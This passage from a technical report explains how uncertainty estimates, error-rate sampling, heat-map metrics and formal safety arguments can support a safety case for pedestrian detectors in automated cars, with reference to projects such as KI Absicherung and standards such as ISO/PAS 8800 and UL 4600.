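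If too many calibration objects have no good mask under any setting, the method fails, and the engineer has to accept a higher error rate or a lower overlap. Even when it succeeds, it does not identify which mask is correct. A planner could avoid the area covered by any of the masks, but the car would then drive more cautiously wherever they disagree.

### Why a poor uncertainty score does not break the guarantee

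So far, every box has received the same margin in pixels. An internal signal can adapt the margin to each box. If u(x) is the uncertainty for image *x*, the engineer divides each calibration error by u(x), finds the quantile *q* as before, and gives a new box the margin q · u(x).

Suppose half of all boxes are easy, with errors spread evenly between 0 and 4 pixels, and half are hard, with errors between 0 and 20 pixels. The engineer wants to cover 90% of labelled boxes and has a very large calibration set.

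| Uncertainty score | Margin for easy boxes | Margin for hard boxes | Average margin | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times higher for hard boxes | 3.6 pixels | 18 pixels | 10.8 pixels | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The same for all | 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 16 pixels | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Five times higher for easy boxes | 80 pixels | 16 pixels | 48 pixels | 100% | 80% | 90% |

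Overall coverage is 90% even when the uncertainty score is exactly reversed, because the rule uses only the ranks of the scores, and a new case is equally likely to have any rank. But the reversed score makes the average margin more than four times as large as the good score does. A car maker could therefore compare two uncertainty methods by the average size of the boxes they need for the same coverage. Box size measures how useful the signal is to the planner more directly than calibration error does.

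The 90% in the last column is only an average, and two of the three scores leave a fifth of the hard boxes uncovered. If the hard boxes are pedestrians at night, the guarantee is true but misleading about their safety. Andéol and colleagues (2025) point out that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual image without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate separately for groups they know in advance, such as night and day, if each group has enough labels. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) uses weighted quantiles to keep the risk closer to the target across different kinds of images, and reports clear improvements for segmentation. This narrows the differences between groups but still does not provide a guarantee for every image.

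The guarantee also requires the data in use to have the same distribution as the calibration data. If hard boxes become 80% of the total, the constant margin covers only 84% of all boxes. The good score still covers 90%, because it covers both groups equally well. But if snow doubles the errors on hard boxes to a maximum of 40 pixels and the uncertainty score does not change, the margin of 18 pixels covers only 45% of them. If half of the boxes are hard, overall coverage then falls to 67.5%, and the drop is not visible in the output.

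### Estimating an error rate with fewer labels

The other use of internal signals is to decide which images people should label. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of frames. The detector makes an error in 20% of the flagged frames and in 0.1% of the others, so the overall error rate is

0.1 · 20% + 0.9 · 0.1% = 2.09%.

The engineer does not know these error rates and can afford 1,000 labels. With 1,000 random frames, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

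√(0.0209 · 0.9791 / 1,000) = 0.45 percentage points.

The engineer could instead label 500 random flagged frames and 500 random others, then weight the two error rates by 0.1 and 0.9. This is stratified sampling, and the standard error is

√(0.1² · 0.2 · 0.8 / 500 + 0.9² · 0.001 · 0.999 / 500) = 0.22 percentage points.

Simple random sampling would need about 4,200 labels to be as precise. The equal split is close to the best split, 584 flagged frames and 416 others.

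If the flag were unrelated to errors, both groups would have an error rate of 2.09%. The weighted estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would be 0.58 percentage points, larger than with randomly chosen frames, because half the labels went to a tenth of the frames. An engineer who doubts the monitor can label frames in proportion to the size of each group, which does no harm if the flag is useless but saves fewer labels than an even split if it works.

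Li and colleagues (2019) use activations instead of a flag to choose a small set of images whose last-hidden-layer activations are distributed like those of all the unlabelled images. In their experiments, this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision. The reduction depends on how closely the activations are related to errors.

DeepEST, which Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo published in 2021, favors images that seem likely to reveal errors, for instance because of low confidence or high surprise. It corrects for this by giving errors on those images less weight. If an image was four times as likely to be selected as under random sampling, an error on it counts a quarter as much. In tests on image classifiers, its accuracy estimates were about as precise as those of other sampling methods, and it found 5 to 30 times as many errors with the same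 number of labels. Developers can use these errors to improve the network.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the signal after labelling. A model predicts the probability of an error, g(x), for each of N unlabelled images. People label *n* further random images and record the actual outcome *e*, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

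(1/N) · Σ g(x) + (1/n) · Σ (e − g(x)),

where the first sum runs over the unlabelled images and the second over the labelled ones. If the model predicts 3% on average and the labelled images show that this is 0.9 percentage points too high, the estimate is 2.1%. The second sum corrects the model's bias, however large it is, as long as both sets of images come from the same distribution.

In the example with the flagged frames, suppose *g* is 20% for flagged frames and 0.1% for the rest, and unlabelled frames are plentiful. With 1,000 random labels, prediction-powered inference has a standard error of 0.41 percentage points, only slightly better than the 0.45 from the labels alone. Stratified sampling gained most of its precision by labelling more flagged frames, which random labelling doesn't do. Prediction-powered inference is more useful when the labels already exist or when the signal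 predicts individual errors almost perfectly.

A smaller standard error does not always give a tighter guaranteed bound. In the stratified sample, the most likely result is about 100 errors in the 500 flagged frames and none in the 500 others. A standard error computed from this sample would treat the error rate of the unflagged frames as exactly zero. Binomial bounds at 97.5% confidence are 23.8% for the flagged frames and 0.74% for the others, which combine to an overall bound of about 3.0% with 95% confidence. A simple random sample with 21 errors in 1,000 frames gives the same bound. Adding two separate bounds is cautious, and a sharper calculation might keep some of the gain from stratifying, but the unflagged frames limit that gain because they make up 90% of the total.

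## What part can these metrics play in an automotive safety case?

An error bound for a detector covers one component, and a safety case has to connect that bound to a claim about the whole car. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) cites ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines such a case as an auditable artefact, so someone outside the project must be able to follow and challenge each step.

### From the top goal to a heat map

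Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, a talk given for the supplier Continental, breaks a safety case down into claims, sub-claims, argument strategies and evidence. Engineers often draw these as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. A simplified, made-up branch for a pedestrian detector might look like this:

- Top goal: the car poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain.
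  - Goal: the car brakes in time for pedestrians in its path.
    - Claim A: the detector misses at most 0.1% of clearly visible pedestrians within braking distance. Evidence: a test on a random labelled sample.
    - Claim B: the detector does not depend on the background to recognize people. Evidence: interpretation precision, and tests with edited backgrounds.
    - Claim C: the car notices most of the remaining errors and slows down. Evidence: the remaining error rate, and driving tests of the fallback.

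Claim A has its own evidence, so it does not depend on the heat maps. Claim B adds a reason to expect similar results on streets that resemble the sample but are not in it. Claim B contains no failure rate, so it is a qualitative argument, which Schwalbe allows alongside deterministic and probabilistic ones.

The toolbox nn-dependability-kit gives heat-map scores a similar role. In the diagram by Cheng and colleagues, the goal of correct training splits into a correctness rate and an understanding of the network's decisions. Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity support only the second. Cheng and colleagues also assume no hardware or software faults, which engineers must address separately under ISO 26262.

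### Which weaknesses the evidence addresses

*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (Schwalbe, Knie et al., 2020) lists four weaknesses that a safety argument has to cover: the network's black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. Heat maps and concept analysis are best suited to the black-box nature and incorrect internal logic. A detector that recognizes people by the pavement under their feet has incorrect internal logic, even if its test score is perfect. Simple performance issues require output metrics, and instability requires tests with disturbed images and video.

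Willers and colleagues give a more detailed list, which matches nine safety concerns with possible remedies. Their "gray-box methods" include heat maps and networks with more interpretable outputs. The table shows where they list these methods and where they list reliable confidence estimates.

| Safety concern | Gray-box methods | Confidence estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Data do not represent the real world | No | Yes |
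| Distribution changes over time | No | Yes |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Yes | No |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | No | Yes |
| Unreliable confidence information | Yes | Yes |
| Brittleness | No | Yes |
| Poor separation of training and test data | No | No |
| Dependence on label quality | No | No |
| Metrics that ignore safety | No | No |

Confidence estimates are listed as a remedy for five concerns and gray-box methods for two, but gray-box methods are the only remedy listed for incomprehensible behaviour. The last three concerns limit the internal metrics themselves. For example, if frames from the same drive are in both the training and the test data, a heat-map score can look too good for the same reason a miss rate can.

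Abrecht and colleagues later revised the list into fourteen concerns. They kept incomprehensibility because it makes the sources of errors hard to trace and limits evaluation mostly to statistical tests of a black box. They also warn that a network's uncertainty estimates can fail to generalize, just like its other predictions. An engineer who lists a remedy for a concern therefore still has to show that it works for the specific detector.

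### A proof with a missing step

Safety arguments in ordinary language can have gaps that nobody notices. In their 2021 paper on enlarged boxes, Cheng and colleagues translated a small argument into formal logic to look for such gaps. Their software enlarges every predicted box by the largest factors needed on the training images. The goal, G1, is that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian on every image in the operational design domain. The first version of the argument had two premises:

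- E1: The training data are a faithful approximation of the domain.
- E2: On every training image, the enlarged box covers the label.

G1 does not follow from E1 and E2. Cheng and colleagues gave E1 an extremely strong meaning, that any relation that holds for the network's boxes on all training images also holds on all images in the domain. Together with E2, this shows that the enlarged box would cover the *label* on every image in the domain, but neither premise is about the actual person.

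Suppose the people who label the images habitually cut off outstretched arms. The enlarged boxes could then cover every label and still leave out an arm, and the car could hit it. The argument needs two more premises:

- E3: On every training image, the label covers the pedestrian.
- E4: If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The proof now works:

1. On any training image, the enlarged box covers the label (E2) and the label covers the pedestrian (E3).
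2. The enlarged box therefore covers the pedestrian on every training image (E4).
3. By E1, the same holds on every image in the domain, which is G1.

Cheng and colleagues checked these steps with the interactive theorem prover PVS. E4 is a truism that has to be stated only because a machine is checking the proof. E3 is a claim about the world that someone has to check, and it corresponds to the concern about label quality.

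The proof shows that G1 follows from the premises, but the premises are hard to meet. E2 fails if the detector misses even one training pedestrian completely, because there is no box to enlarge. Taken literally, E1 covers every rule that assigns a box to an image, including an artificial rule that assigns one box to all training images and a different box to all others. Because this rule assigns the first box to every training image, E1 requires it to assign that box to every image in the domain. That is possible only if the training set contains the entire domain.

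A usable argument has to replace E1 with a random sample and a bound. The enlarged box can leave out part of a person only if it fails to cover the label or the label fails to cover the person, so

P(person not covered) ≤ P(label not covered) + P(label leaves out part of the person).

Suppose an engineer draws 3,000 pedestrians independently and at random from the domain after training and finds neither kind of failure. The probability of each kind is then at most 0.12% with 97.5% confidence, so the goal fails for at most 0.25% of pedestrians with 95% confidence. This claim is weaker than "always", but the data can support it. It also requires someone to compare all 3,000 labels with the images.

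### Why the combined confidence is only an upper bound

Some safety engineers assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine these into an overall confidence in the top goal. One common method is Dempster's rule, from a mathematical theory of evidence. Cheng and colleagues point out that someone with 100% confidence in both E1 and E2 might conclude that G1 deserves the same, although G1 does not follow without E3.

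As a simple example, suppose an assessor has 95% confidence in E1 and 98% in E2, and treats them as independent, which gives a combined confidence of 93%. If the assessor then notices E3 and has only 70% confidence in the labels, the figure falls to 65%. Adding another necessary premise can lower the product but never raise it, so until the logic is complete, the combined figure is an upper bound on how much support the argument gives, although the goal could still be true for other reasons.

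### The same test for a heat-map argument

An argument that starts from heat maps might have these premises:

- M1: On the test images, most of the heat lies on the pedestrian in every detection.
- M2: The test images represent the operational design domain.

Suppose the goal is that the detector finds every clearly visible pedestrian within braking distance. Even if M2 is as strong as E1, the two premises only show that the heat will lie on the people whom the detector finds. The argument needs at least three more premises:

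- M3: The outlines used for scoring match the people in the images.
- M4: The heat maps show what the detector relies on.
- M5: If a detector relies on people's bodies when it finds them, it finds everyone whose body is clearly visible.

M3 resembles E3, and people can check it the same way. M4 is an empirical claim about a method. Tests with randomized weights, deletion scores and edited images can check it, but only for the kinds of streets they include.

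The main difficulty is M5. It already contains most of the goal, so the heat maps would add little even if M5 were true. M5 is also doubtful, because a detector that relies on bright jackets can miss someone in a dark coat.

Heat maps are more useful for the modest Claim B, that the detector does not depend on the background when it finds people. This claim requires M1 to M4 but not M5, and tests with edited backgrounds can check it directly. Claim B does not cover the miss rate, which still falls under Claim A.

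An argument based on the remaining error rate has fewer gaps because it starts by counting the errors that triggered no warning. It still needs correct labels, a random sample from the domain, and evidence that the car reacts safely to a warning. But it doesn't need a premise about why a property of the network's internals should matter, because the labelled outcomes measure how well the warnings work.

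### What the projects achieved

KI Absicherung, the project behind much of this work, had 24 partners and a budget of €41 million, including €19.2 million in funding, according to *KI Absicherung*, a short online description. It worked on pedestrian detection in single frames from cameras and lidar. According to Schwalbe's slides, its vision was to make the safety of AI functions for highly automated driving provable. The slides by Volkswagen (2021), which led the consortium, show the planned route from hazard analysis through safety goals and requirements to an assurance case.

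Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* describes the project's core achievement as an industry consensus on a method for building an evidence-based safety argument. The project also developed test methods to produce usable evidence. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, 2021) likewise describes an overall approach that links specifications, data, metrics and risk analysis. Agreement on the form of an argument is useful to manufacturers, suppliers and assessors, who would otherwise each invent their own, but it does not show that any particular heat-map or concept score predicts missed pedestrians.

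Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes another project that uses pedestrian detection, in three use cases of increasing complexity. It still lists the limited traceability of AI decisions among the obstacles to demonstrating safety.

There are also few published results from industrial use of nn-dependability-kit. Audi's motorway component was for level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. Cheng and colleagues give no figures for how its error rate changed.

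One of their public examples shows a stronger kind of evidence than a heat map. A small network chooses which of up to ten detected vehicles an adaptive cruise control should follow. If the camera detects only eight vehicles, slots nine and ten are empty, and the network must never choose them. The kit's formal verification checks whether any input in a given range could make the network choose an empty slot. If it can rule this out, the result holds for every input in the range, including untested ones. However, engineers must be able to specify the forbidden output in numbers, which is easy for "choose an empty slot" but not for "overlook a pedestrian", because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels.

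In the road-tunnel project that Sahu and colleagues describe, the kit's perturbation loss revealed that the detector had a serious problem with added noise, which lowered its confidence by 95% on average.

The developers added noisy images to the training data and trained two new models. One coped better with snow and haze, and the other with noise from the camera hardware. They chose the second because weather affects only the cameras near the tunnel entrances, while hardware noise can affect any camera. The new system did better than the old one in a working tunnel. This is a good example of a metric leading to a specific improvement, but the metric, perturbation loss, needs only the network's output confidence.

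The team did not follow the kit's goal diagram either. They chose metrics through detailed discussions with the developers and left out the runtime monitor because human operators check the alarms. Leaving it out is reasonable for a tunnel control room, but a driverless car has no such operator. The tunnel project therefore offers little evidence for using the monitor in a driverless car.

### What standards and regulators require

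Abrecht and colleagues say that the concept of safety concerns inspired work on ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Fraunhofer IAIS reported that the results of KI Absicherung would go to the committee responsible for the document. ISO published it in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which carries less weight than a full international standard. It gives manufacturers a framework for collecting evidence and building an assurance argument, but it sets no general pass mark for explainability or uncertainty.

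UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case. It requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during use to check whether the claims in the safety case still hold. It leaves the manufacturer to justify which values are acceptable.

Internal metrics could be useful as such indicators because most of them need no labels. Suppose the safety case assumes that at most 5% of images have high uncertainty, and the fleet reports 9% after a winter in a new region. Engineers would know that an assumption behind their error bound had failed, and that they needed newly labelled images to find out whether the detector misses more people there.

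Neither these two standards nor the UN rules of June 2026 set a minimum heat-map score or a maximum calibration error that every detector has to meet. A manufacturer may include such scores in its safety case but has to explain what they contribute.

This freedom is well justified. Adler and Kläs argue in *Safety in AI systems* that regulatory requirements belong near the top of an assurance case. Detailed requirements lower down may not be part of every valid safety argument and can restrict designs or add costs for no benefit. For example, requiring an interpretation precision of 90% could penalize legitimate use of context. The disadvantage is that, without a table of limits, assessors need enough expertise to recognize a weak metric.

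### How far a detector test is from a safe car

The most direct evidence of safety would be a long record of driving without serious crashes. If the target is at most one fatal crash in 10 million hours of driving, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a fatal crash to support it with 95% confidence. If one fatal crash occurred, the fleet would need about 47 million hours. A thousand cars driving eight hours a day would take roughly ten years to reach 30 million.

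By then the manufacturer would have changed the software many times, so the early hours would have been driven with outdated versions. The hours also have to be driven in the conditions the claim covers. Cheng and colleagues criticize driving as many kilometres as possible because the scenes may be highly repetitive. They add that a practical description of driving conditions can easily have 40 categories. Even with only two options in each, that makes about 1.1 trillion combinations.

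Willers and colleagues therefore conclude that field testing must be combined with other methods. This is the best-known argument for looking inside the network, and it is correct but incomplete. Indirect evidence is much weaker than direct evidence, and it doesn't become stronger just because direct evidence is hard to get.

A detector with a proven error rate of at most 0.1% per image, processing ten camera images a second, handles 36,000 images an hour and could make up to 36 errors an hour on average. To meet the target of one fatal crash in 10 million hours, the rest of the safety case would have to show that no more than one in 360 million of these errors leads to a fatal crash. Most errors will be harmless, and other sensors will catch many of the rest, but most of the argument still has to come from tracking, redundancy and driving behaviour.

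A runtime monitor that catches 85% of the errors would reduce the 36 errors an hour to about five. That helps, but the detector's error rate is more than eight powers of ten above the target, and the monitor would reduce it by less than one. A heat-map score reduces errors only if developers use it to find and repair a weakness. Engineers can, however, recompute it in days for every new version, while compiling the driving record would take years.

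### Supporting evidence or false assurance?

One reason to include internal metrics is that ordinary tests can miss a network's weaknesses. Abrecht and colleagues note that two networks can perform equally well by the measure used in training but have completely different hidden weaknesses. If the test images do not expose the difference, the networks' internals may provide the only sign of it. Willers and colleagues also recommend examining cases in which the network was right but very uncertain, because it may have been right by chance. An output metric counts these cases as successes, so it gives engineers no reason to re-examine them.

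Schwalbe and colleagues argue for diverse evidence in any safety case involving a neural network. This is sensible if the different kinds of evidence can fail in different ways. A miss rate and a heat-map score from the same 3,000 images are less diverse than they seem. If those images contain no wheelchair users, neither score can show how the detector responds to them. An assessor who counts the two scores as independent therefore gives too much weight to one dataset.

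A good score should raise an assessor's confidence more when unsound detectors rarely get one. Suppose an assessor thinks a detector has an 80% chance of being sound, and 95% of sound detectors pass a heat-map test.

| Share of unsound detectors that pass | Assessor's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 80% |

In the last row, the test is worthless, even though the detector passes it and the images added to the safety case look convincing. An assessor may gain false assurance by assuming that the first row applies when the last one does. Heat maps are especially likely to cause this mistake because a map that highlights a person looks right even when an edge detector could have produced it.

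Developers can estimate how often unsound detectors pass by deliberately building some. They could train one group on images in which nearly all pedestrians stand on pavements, another on images in which nearly all wear bright jackets, and a third on varied images, then check which detectors the metric flags. Schwalbe's criteria for evidence support this kind of test. They require that a method measure what the claim needs, be known to work, and suit the case at hand. For claims about performance, she adds statistical significance and representative test data.

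Such an experiment might show that interpretation precision reliably identifies detectors that depend on pavements but misses those that depend on jackets. The score could then support Claim B, but not a broader claim that the detector "understands" pedestrians.

A bad score is worth investigating even without this calibration, because it gives engineers something specific to test. Before the test, developers should write down which result would make them withdraw the claim, so that a good score doesn't become a formality.
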